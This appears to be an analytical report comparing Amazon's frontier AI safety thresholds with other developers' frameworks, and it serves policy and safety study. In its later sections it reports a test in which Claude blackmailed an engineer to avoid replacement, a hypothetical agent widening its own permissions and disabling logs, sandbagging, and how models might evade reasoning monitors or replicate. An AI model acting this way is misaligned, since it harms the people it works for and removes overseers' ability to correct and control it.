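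On the plain reading, a model must help with both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to meet the cyber threshold. Amazon joins the two with "and", and "such vulnerabilities" refers back to the new, high-value ones, so the model must help someone exploit the same kind of flaw it helps to find. A model that finds serious unknown flaws but can't help anyone turn them into attacks would then stay below the threshold. So would a model that finds nothing new but automates attacks through known flaws, against the many organisations that haven't installed the fixes.

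One reasonable argument for letting the flaw-finding model through is that a threshold that caught every good flaw-finder would also catch tools that defenders use. OpenAI excluded vulnerability discovery from its lowest cyber level because, it reasoned, the harm comes mainly from building and using an exploit. But a moderately skilled person might do the remaining steps by hand, or sell the flaw to someone who could.

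The case for letting through the model that exploits known flaws is much weaker. One of Google's two cyber levels covers a drastic fall in the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, and it doesn't require the attacker to find anything new. Such attacks can seriously harm a hospital with outdated software, and automation makes it possible to carry out a great many of them, although Amazon could argue that each one is too small to count as severe.

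In other ways, Amazon's cyber threshold is easier to cross than its CBRN threshold. The attacker doesn't have to succeed "reliably" or complete an operation, and the target doesn't have to be a power grid or a government. A model that let students find and exploit serious new flaws would cross the cyber threshold even if the students didn't know what to do once inside a network.

### The other developers' thresholds in February 2025

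The table compares Amazon's thresholds with those the other three developers had in force when Amazon published its framework. OpenAI had four levels in each domain, and the table shows the High level. OpenAI could not deploy a model at that level until safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium.

| Developer and domain | Actor | Baseline | Outcome | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, CBRN | Non-expert | Other public research or tools | Reliably produces and deploys a weapon | 1 |
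| Anthropic, CBRN | People with a basic technical background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtains, produces or deploys a weapon | 1 |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Anyone with basic training, or an expert | Existing resources, such as textbooks | Creates a threat (for an expert, a new one) | 4 |
| Google, CBRN | Low-resourced actor | No generative AI | Far more able to cause mass casualties | 1 |
| Amazon, cyber | Moderately skilled, undergraduate level | Other public research or tools | Finds new high-value flaws and automates their exploitation | 1 |
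| Anthropic, cyber | None set | None set | No threshold, only a promise to investigate | 0 |
| OpenAI, cyber | The model, acting without a person | None set | Develops high-value exploits, or carries out a detailed attack plan | 4 |
| Google, cyber | None set | AI tools of 2024, for one level | Much cheaper attacks on weak targets, or tenfold cheaper high-impact attacks | 2 |

Amazon committed to more on cyberattacks than Anthropic, which had no formal cyber threshold at the time. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and promised to consult experts, run tests before or after deployment, and publish updates roughly every six months. It didn't set a threshold partly because the right one was unclear and partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

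Amazon's cyber threshold depends on the help a model gives a person. OpenAI's Medium level also measured a form of uplift, how much faster a model makes human attackers, but its High and Critical levels were based on what a model can do "without human intervention". An evaluator can test that by giving the model a target and seeing how far it gets, without volunteers or a control group. Amazon's threshold is closer to a realistic crime but slower and more expensive to test.

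Having several levels gives a company some warning. OpenAI could see a model move from Low to Medium before it had to take drastic action. Google had one or two levels per domain but added an "alert threshold", a test result that should prompt a closer look before a model reaches the level itself. Amazon's framework has no intermediate point below its threshold.

The companies also differ in what they do when the evidence is unclear, and this may matter more than the wording. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed. Amazon acts when its evaluations "demonstrate" or, in another passage, "indicate" that a model has crossed. In the invented trial with 110 people, the uplift could have been anything from 1 to 29 points. Anthropic could hardly have called that proof of safety, while Amazon could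 fairly say that nobody had demonstrated a danger. Many results will be this unclear when a threshold is as loosely worded as "material uplift".

By late 2026 the other three developers had all revised their frameworks. OpenAI uses High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps levels for CBRN and cyber. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on risk reports and a safety roadmap.

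### Borrowed and original phrases

Much of Amazon's wording closely matches earlier frameworks, though this doesn't prove that Amazon copied them. The closest match to the CBRN threshold is in a policy published in 2024 by Magic, a small developer of AI coding models. In the passage that METR reproduces, Magic worries about a model that provides "expert-level guidance" with which "a non-expert malicious actor" could make a pandemic agent. Amazon's threshold also describes a model giving expert guidance to a non-expert, but it covers all CBRN weapons rather than only pandemic agents.

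Magic's cyber threshold involves a "Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor", which resembles Amazon's attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding. Magic also specifies that this actor has three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, and a target in critical infrastructure. Amazon includes none of these details.

Other phrases resemble the larger developers' wording. Anthropic had already paired creating a CBRN weapon with deploying it. OpenAI had already called the exploits that concerned it "high-value" and used search engines as a point of comparison. Meta, whose framework came out in the same month as Amazon's, described low- and moderate-skill people who can "consistently" carry out laboratory procedures, and the automatic discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws. The timing makes it hard to tell whether Meta or Amazon influenced the other or both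 drew on the same discussions.

Fewer phrases seem to be Amazon's own. In METR's March 2025 comparison, no other company's biological or CBRN threshold mentions "interactive" instruction or describes the uplift as "material". The comparison also has no exact counterpart to the cyber threshold's requirement that a moderately skilled person both find new flaws and automate their exploitation, although it has one for each half.

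## The threshold for automated AI research

Automated AI R&D is the only one of Amazon's three risk domains that doesn't depend on someone intending harm. A model that plans an experiment, writes the code, analyzes the results and chooses the next experiment is doing the ordinary work of an AI company, which isn't harmful in itself.

AI research has so far depended on people, who need time to think, write code and argue over results. A model that took over their work could help build a better model, which would be a better researcher in turn. Safety testing, security and regulation would then have less and less time to catch up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives roughly this reason for concern, warning that fully automated AI research could shorten the time available for dealing with other risks and outpace governance. Anthropic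 gave a similar reason in 2024 and added that a model able to automate AI research may be an early sign that models will soon automate research in other fields.

Amazon's reason is narrower and more indirect, since the harm would come from a later model with worse CBRN, cyber or other severe risks. Amazon would test that model for weapons and cyber abilities anyway, but a separate threshold for automated research is still worth having if it lets a company act before that model exists, or if someone outside the company might build it without testing it. Meta decided against a separate threshold and, as METR noted, in early 2025 treated automated AI R&D as an "enabling" capability, something to allow for when testing a model for other dangers.

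### What the threshold requires

A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it is capable of "replacing human researchers" and "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of ...", and only if those frontier models "will pose severe risk". Amazon's examples of severe risk are speeding up the development of enhanced CBRN weapons and offensive cyber methods.

A model could do 90% of a company's research and still be below Amazon's threshold, however much it sped up the work. The model might propose experiments, run them and draft the conclusions, while a small staff set the goals, checked the results and did the remaining 10%. Some researchers would still have jobs, so the model would not have replaced them or *fully* automated the research.

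That could be a lot faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project used to take 100 days of human work. The model does 90 days' worth almost at once, and people spend 10 days on the rest and another 10 checking the model's work. The project now takes 20 days, so the company can do five times as much research in a year. The gain shrinks if research also has to wait for computers. With a further 100 days of experiments that can't be sped up, the project goes from 200 days to 120, only about 1.7 times as fast. So a model that does 90% of the work may speed research up greatly or only modestly, and Amazon's threshold doesn't apply in either case.

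The best reason for putting the threshold at full automation is that it marks a real change. As long as people do some necessary part of the work, research can't move faster than they do, and they have a chance of noticing that something has gone wrong. Without them, the limit is computing power, which is how Anthropic described full self-improvement in a 2026 report covered by The Decoder. An earlier threshold would also be hard to define, because programmers everywhere use AI to write code and nobody would call every coding assistant a severe risk. But a company needs time to prepare safeguards, and here too Amazon has no earlier checkpoint.

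It is strange that the threshold includes deployment. A model that did all the research and engineering for its successor but handed the release to a person would still have left out a step. At Amazon, people always take that step, because senior leaders decide whether to launch. The threshold concerns what a model can do rather than what Amazon allows it to do, so a model could still meet it under Amazon's rules. But the framework doesn't explain how a tester would establish that a model could manage a launch.

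The condition about severe risk is even harder to test, because it concerns models that nobody has built yet. Under a strict reading, it exempts a model that could run an entire laboratory by itself, as long as the models it made were harmless. Amazon could argue that no successor would pose a severe risk because it would test each one and add safeguards, which would make the threshold almost impossible to cross inside Amazon. A more generous reading is that Amazon assumes such successors would be dangerous, and the final words only describe that danger. The grammar fits the strict reading better, but the generous reading better explains why the threshold exists.

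In some respects the threshold is less demanding than it could be. It does not require "material uplift", so a model could cross it even if a competitor's model could do the same. It also has no cost limit or speed requirement, so a model that replaced every researcher would cross it even if it cost ten times as much or worked no faster than they did.

### The other developers' thresholds in February 2025

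When Amazon published its framework, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had thresholds for automated AI research, and each had at least one that a model could reach long before it replaced every researcher. The table compares them with Amazon's. The wording for Google DeepMind and OpenAI comes from the passages that METR reproduces.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | What follows |
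|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Replace researchers and fully automate the making and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risk | No public deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher, *or* sharply accelerate progress | At least stronger security against theft |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
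| Google DeepMind, level 2 | Fully automate AI R&D at a competitive cost | Security against most operations by leading state-level hackers |
| OpenAI, High | Carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | No deployment until safeguards lower the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Do AI research fully autonomously | No further development until safeguards lower the risk |

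A model would meet Anthropic's threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Anthropic would judge the first from the model's performance on representative tasks. Effective scaling is a measure that combines the growth in computing power used for training with improvements in how well developers use it.

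Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, computing power for frontier training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training another threefold, for a combined gain of about 35-fold a year. It set the threshold at two years of such progress within one year, which is about 1,200-fold (35 times 35), and rounded this to 1,000. The estimate is rough, since the last of the three factors was informal, but it shows what Anthropic meant by "dramatic" acceleration.

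Anthropic also had an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do this was safely below the full threshold. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and it promised to test for the full threshold from then on.

OpenAI didn't yet treat AI research as its own category. It put self-improvement under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The Critical level involves research done "fully autonomously", but OpenAI's example of it is much more modest than Amazon's threshold. A model would qualify if it found and confirmed a way to train with half the computing power, even if it couldn't replace OpenAI's staff or build a whole new model. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate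 tracked category in April 2025, two months after Amazon's framework came out.

Of the three, Google DeepMind's level 2 is the closest to Amazon's threshold, since both require the whole process to be automated. Google DeepMind's reason is also similar, as it was concerned that people could misuse such models in ways that led to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. But Google DeepMind also had a lower level that a model could reach just by speeding up research. It recommended tighter security for both of its research levels than for its CBRN and cyber levels, whereas Amazon has one set of measures for all three domains.

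Two other texts resemble Amazon's threshold in smaller ways. Magic, which develops coding models, had a threshold for a model that could "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers", citing the risk that other dangerous abilities would spread or be enhanced. A US government memorandum of October 2024 told the country's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the "development and deployment of other models" with cyber, chemical, biological or autonomous malicious capabilities. Amazon's threshold also combines automated deployment with dangerous capabilities in the resulting models. Amazon doesn't cite the memorandum, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, but none of the other three developers' thresholds mentions deployment in this way.

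### Research inside the company

Amazon's one firm rule is not to deploy a model publicly without appropriate safeguards. This suits weapons risks fairly well, because Amazon has no use for a model's ability to coach someone through making a pathogen, and the public is in danger mainly once people can use the model.

The same rule works badly for automated research, because Amazon is a likely user of an automated researcher. It could use the model to develop its successor as soon as training finished, and get much of the benefit without releasing anything. Filters and refusals wouldn't help either, because they are meant to keep an ability from people who shouldn't have it, and Amazon's own staff would want this ability and have a legitimate reason to use it.

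Work of this kind already happens on a huge scale before any release, so a rule about public deployment does not cover it. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions made in August 2026 by AI agents working on its own systems, and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

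Parts of Amazon's framework could apply to internal use. Amazon promises to evaluate models "on an ongoing basis, including during training", so it could discover that a model had crossed the threshold well before launch. The testing team would then have to tell senior leaders. One sentence commits the development team to applying appropriate safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and doesn't mention release. The security measures would make an unreleased model harder to steal. Amazon also says it will use the framework to guide decisions about development as well as launches. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to the OECD, describes evaluating risks throughout a frontier model's lifecycle.

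These passages make it unlikely that Amazon would build an automated researcher without its executives knowing. They place much weaker limits on what happens after that. Amazon doesn't specify how often it will test during training, and it requires no review before employees start using a model. It describes its safety measures as preventing people from drawing out a dangerous ability "following deployment". In several places Amazon writes "deploy" without "publicly", which could include deployment to its own staff, but the framework never defines the word.

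Amazon could also point out that it would test any successor before releasing it. This is a good answer to the worry that automated research would put a more dangerous model in the hands of the public, though a weaker one if research moves so fast that a model helps build the next one before Amazon finishes testing the first. Testing before release also doesn't address the risk that thieves steal a dangerous successor or an employee misuses it before launch, or the risk of covert sabotage, which Amazon itself raised in its later Nova reports.

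Other developers had already written rules for this stage. Anthropic's 2024 policy applied its deployment standards to use by employees as well as customers, and required access controls and monitoring for internal use of models that needed its stronger safeguards. It also committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model's capabilities came to require stronger security than the company had in place. OpenAI's rule barred it from further developing a model that was still at the Critical level after safeguards, whether or not it planned a release.

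### How much AI research AI does now

In February 2025, full automation of AI research was a distant prospect, and it could seem a reasonable point at which to start worrying. By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of the research at one leading developer, and Anthropic has published figures showing how much of this a full-automation threshold misses.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic's own index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4 AI "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records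 for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate instance assigned the levels.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

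These numbers call for some caution because Claude was grading Claude, and Anthropic sells the product that did well. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of their importance, since the 10% of work that AI barely contributes to could include choosing what to research. But the rise over six months is large enough that the grading would have to be very poor to account for it.

None of this would meet Amazon's threshold. A company could go from 26% to 50% or even 99% of its research under AI leadership and have no obligation to add a safeguard, as long as people still supervised. The threshold would be met once the AI system ran everything without supervision, even if it was slow or expensive. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a similar figure for its own research, so it isn't possible to tell how much of that research AI leads.

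The share of work is also an incomplete measure, because the original worry was about speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Claude had written a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and the company judged that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

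Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used another method and reached a higher figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research output would have grown by less. Kwa calculated that, if each line was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and his result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. The two estimates also measure different things. A researcher can produce twice as much while the company's research speeds up by less, because everyone is waiting for the same computers, as in the example of the 200-day project.

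Other evidence suggests that models have passed the early warnings of 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark to nearly saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Anthropic's old checkpoint was tasks of two to eight hours. If Amazon had adopted a similar checkpoint, a model with this ability would have triggered preparations for the actual threshold.

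### The definitions Anthropic and OpenAI use now

Anthropic has since moved its threshold much closer to Amazon's. In March 2025 it split the two alternatives into separate levels, and in 2026 it rewrote the policy. Automating an entry-level researcher's job was once enough, but under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, models must be able to substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.

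It kept an alternative based on speed. A model also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress, so Kwa's estimate wouldn't be enough to show that Claude had crossed the threshold.

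The July revision also addressed the case where progress would have slowed for other reasons and only AI tools keep it at its usual pace. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress is far faster than it would be without AI, because nothing suggests a runaway acceleration. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so Amazon's vague wording may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

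So Amazon can fairly say that a company with far more experience of automated research set a similarly high bar. But the rest of Anthropic's approach differs from Amazon's. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems that it relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work, and this applies well before full automation. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already reported on. Its regular risk reports must at least cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

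OpenAI kept two levels, High and Critical, when it made self-improvement a separate category. In the wording that METR compared in December 2025, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D, as shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, sustained for several months.

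A company where AI leads a quarter of the research and collaborates on nearly all of it sounds very much like OpenAI's description of its High threshold, although OpenAI wrote that description for its own staff, not Anthropic's. At High, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and effective safeguards before deployment. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

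## Risks in earlier frameworks that Amazon left out

OpenAI's self-improvement category came out of a broader one called model autonomy, which Amazon never adopted. By February 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also discussed persuasion, autonomous replication and deceptive alignment. Amazon has no threshold for any of these. In METR's March 2025 comparison, seven of the twelve policies list at least one risk of this kind. The other five include Amazon's, Anthropic's and Meta's.

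### Persuasion

OpenAI worried about persuasion mainly because AI makes it cheap. Changing someone's mind usually takes a skilled person and a lot of time, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore set its 2023 levels by comparing models with human persuaders:

- **Low:** the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it matches ordinary human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person.
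- **High:** it matches a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election.
- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

A controlled trial could check the Medium level by comparing the model's version of an op-ed with a real one. It is much less clear how testers would check the High level, because they couldn't include a national political leader in such a trial. OpenAI wanted the comparison to be empirical but didn't describe a test.

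In a two-sentence footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised persuasion as a risk but judged that it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited using its models to spread misinformation. Amazon has said less about persuasion than Anthropic did in that footnote.

### Model autonomy and replication

Model autonomy is a model's ability to get things done without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tracked it for two reasons. A criminal could use an autonomous model to run a large operation that adapts to attempts to shut it down. A model would also need autonomy to copy itself out of its developer's computers, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI's examples of acquiring resources at the Medium level included renting a server from AWS.

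To replicate autonomously, a model would have to obtain its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, install a working copy, and earn or steal enough money to keep the copy running. Each copy could then do the same. OpenAI put this ability at its Critical level because a model that could survive this way would be very difficult to control. Magic also set a threshold for replication, which a model would reach if it could pay for its copies through cybercrime when given its weights and told to do so.

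Anthropic was less sure how much replication mattered. Its original 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model with early forms of this ability. In October 2024, Anthropic made replication part of a checkpoint that also covered automated research. Reaching that checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require the stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought the levels it had first considered would justify those safeguards.

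Anthropic gave its reason for the demotion in the changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but only as a conclusion, without the analysis behind it, so an outsider couldn't judge whether the demotion was right. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the change unsettling and complained, a little unfairly, that Anthropic hadn't explained it.

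Google DeepMind went further and removed autonomy as a separate domain in February 2025. Google explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. Its analysis also suggested that the risk of people misusing an autonomous model called for no extra deployment safeguards and only fairly modest security. So when Amazon left autonomy out, two of the three best-known developers had just reduced the role of autonomy in their own frameworks.

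### Deceptive alignment

METR calls a model deceptively aligned if it appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching but secretly pursues different ones. Google DeepMind defined the risk more broadly, as AI systems purposefully undermining human control, and set two levels for it.

A model reaches level 1 if it has enough "situational awareness" and "stealth" that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about its own situation, such as whether anyone is checking its work. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Google's main safeguard at this level is an automated monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Testers then run "control evaluations" to check whether the monitor would catch a model that was trying to cause harm.

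At level 2, a model can get past the monitor too. Google had no safeguard ready for this and listed it as future work.

The timing may partly explain why Amazon has nothing similar. Google DeepMind (2025) announced these levels on 4 February and acknowledged that the first version of its framework had focused mainly on misuse. Amazon seems to have been finishing its own framework only days later. But Anthropic had already anticipated misalignment in its 2024 policy, where it expected to have to make a strong case about the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals once the model could automate AI research.

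### Harm without a misuser

Amazon's definition of its thresholds includes the words "if misused", which explains why the framework leaves out deceptive alignment, where the model itself is the problem. The wording only partly explains why it leaves out autonomy and replication, because a criminal could tell a model to copy itself. It doesn't explain why persuasion is missing, since a propagandist who uses a model to swing an election is misusing it.

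If a company asks an AI agent to reduce its cloud bill, the agent might give itself wider permissions to work faster, then turn off the logs that would have revealed this. Nobody would have misused the agent, and the company's request would pass Amazon's input filters, which screen for malicious or illegal prompts and for attempts to bypass a model's training.

Some of Amazon's general precautions would still help. Amazon trains its models to behave as it wants, limits what each employee can access, and monitors for unusual access. The access limits would also hinder a disobedient AI agent if Amazon applied them to agents. But Amazon describes these controls as protection against people, and no test of a model's own conduct triggers stricter ones.

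Amazon's framework covers harm that a model causes by itself only indirectly, through automated AI R&D. But a model could learn to deceive its monitors, or to pay for copies of itself, well before it could replace every researcher at an AI company.

Amazon's cyber tests would detect some of the same abilities, because a model that can break into computers for a criminal can probably also do so on its own initiative. The safeguards leave a larger gap than the tests. If a model crossed the cyber threshold, Amazon would try to stop malicious users from using the model to break into computers, but this would do little to stop the model from doing so without being asked.

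### The case for leaving these risks out

The best reason for the omission is that these risks are hard to measure. In early 2025, nobody had a reliable test for deceptive alignment. xAI's draft framework covered loss of control, but xAI admitted that its evaluations and safeguards for it were "not yet fully developed". Google DeepMind called its own approach exploratory. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it still described its misalignment levels as "intended for illustration only" and didn't attach explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept.

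The evidence of danger was also limited. Google took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was, and Anthropic had just decided that early signs of replication didn't require stronger protection. Amazon could reasonably have concluded that it was better to list only the few risks it could test.

Amazon can also cite OpenAI in support of leaving out persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its own framework two months after Amazon's came out. OpenAI's April 2025 revision introduced five conditions for tracking a capability closely. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, "net new" (not achievable with existing tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these conditions, but didn't specify which it failed. It suggested that many of the problems needed society-wide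 solutions, and said it would address them through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations.

OpenAI's decision is decent support for leaving persuasion out, but Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation five months later, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. Two companies with similar evidence came to opposite conclusions, so Amazon could have defended either choice.

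OpenAI's revision gives much less support for Amazon's omission of autonomy. OpenAI moved replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction) into a new group of "research categories", which are risks it promises to study but doesn't yet think it can measure or model well enough. The group also includes undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it could. Some of these categories already trigger requirements. For example, if a model has long-range autonomy and reaches the High level in any tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against the model itself being misaligned.

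### The case against

OpenAI's research categories also show that the difficulty of measuring a risk is a good reason not to set a firm threshold, but a poor reason not to mention the risk. By February 2025 Anthropic had a list of capabilities it would investigate without a threshold, and Google DeepMind had its exploratory levels. With very little effort, Amazon could have written a paragraph naming autonomy and deception, admitting that it couldn't test for them properly, and promising to look again in a year.

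The evidence has also grown since then. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

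Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model had little choice except to blackmail someone or accept its replacement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Claude would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. The result does show that a model can choose a seriously harmful act that nobody requested. That behaviour would fall far short of Amazon's thresholds, because it involves no weapon, software flaw or AI research.

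Anthropic's figures from its own operations are less dramatic but closer to real work. In August 2026, its monitor blocked only about one agent action in 47,000. If an action is roughly the same as a decision, that is about 21,000 blocked actions across a billion decisions. Many were probably honest mistakes or false alarms, so the number of agents that defied their instructions could be far smaller. Still, a company that runs agents on this scale needs a monitor whether or not it expects anyone to misuse them.

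Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the two risk areas Meta covered before. Meta says it bases its scenarios on threat modelling with experts.

Amazon's own products make it harder to defend leaving out deception and self-replication. Amazon describes Ergo as an "agentic reasoning model" built for developing software and carrying out business tasks. Ergo also has open weights, so it could spread without escaping from Amazon, and Amazon can't monitor the reasoning of copies that customers run on their own hardware. None of this means that Ergo is deceptive or able to replicate, but testing for either would fall outside the framework's three domains.

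### What Europe and California require

Regulators have since included some of these risks in their own lists. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI law. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), from working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user in its definition of catastrophic risk, but does not mention persuasion.

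Amazon signed the EU Code in 2025 and appears on the European Commission's list of signatories. By signing, it agreed to assess manipulation and loss of control, the two risks on the EU list that its own framework leaves out, for any of its models advanced enough to come under the safety chapter. Amazon may have assessed these risks in documents it gave to regulators, but no public Amazon document that does so has been found.

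As of early December 2026, no Amazon threshold for persuasion, autonomous replication or deceptive alignment has been found. Amazon comes closest in its reports on the Nova models, where it raises misaligned research cycles and sabotage as part of automated AI R&D.

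## How the categories reached Amazon

Amazon doesn't explain where its three risk domains came from. But it had discussed dangerous AI capabilities with governments and other developers for a year and a half before publishing the framework, and those discussions produced public documents. Two of the domains were on a list that Amazon accepted in July 2023. The third, automated AI R&D, appeared later, and its origin is harder to trace.

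### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). One commitment was to red-team new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects that the companies agreed to give particular attention:

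- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to develop or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as helping people discover and exploit vulnerabilities
- the effects of a model using tools or interacting with other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The first two items on the 2023 list closely match Amazon's first two domains, and Amazon's cyber threshold has the same two steps of discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them. The list includes self-replication but not nuclear weapons or automated AI research. Amazon had therefore agreed to test for self-replication about eighteen months before publishing a framework that leaves it out. In its own announcement, Amazon repeated the promise to test for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas".

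These obligations were fairly light. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, and the White House named Amazon's Titan among the models already available. A company could keep the promise by testing whether a new model could help with biological weapons and reporting the result, without deciding in advance what result would stop a release. The companies also promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety standards.

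### Amazon's answer to the British government

That autumn, the British government asked companies to describe their practices in nine areas ahead of an AI safety summit it was hosting in November. The first area was what it called responsible capability scaling. The government wanted each company's policy for managing increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which the company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model or, where appropriate, developing it. Anthropic had published such a policy in September.

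Amazon's October 2023 reply, *AI Safety Summit*, gives no threshold or condition for stopping. Instead, it describes in six sentences how Amazon assessed risk at the time. AWS looked at how people would use a model, worked through possible threats and red-teamed the model. It then considered whether a malicious person could do more harm, or would be more likely to do harm, with the model than with "access to the internet alone". Amazon reported that its Titan models posed no added safety risk by that standard.

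Amazon was already using a form of uplift in 2023, before it joined the Forum or promised to write a framework. Anthropic's policy of the previous month also compared models with search engines and textbooks. Amazon's 2023 wording is arguably stricter than the 2025 version, because "the internet alone" suggests a comparison with someone who has no AI model, whereas the framework doesn't specify whether that person has one.

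Amazon also doubted that anyone could yet write the kind of policy the government wanted. It argued that researchers first needed a shared way to define and measure capabilities, a better understanding of how capabilities relate to risk, and methods for provably constraining how a model uses its capabilities. On the second point, it wrote that "capability does not necessarily correlate with risk".

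This is a reasonable objection. A model that knows a great deal of virology may do no harm if only vetted researchers can use it, while a weaker model that anyone can download may do a lot of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) later conceded much of this point, calling capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" and warning that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system, though the Forum still considered such thresholds a good compromise.

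By the time the Forum published that briefing, on 7 February 2025, Amazon had based its whole framework on capability thresholds. Amazon didn't mention its earlier doubts or explain what had changed. It may not have changed its mind. The Seoul commitments obliged it to set thresholds of some kind, and most companies that had published frameworks used capability thresholds.

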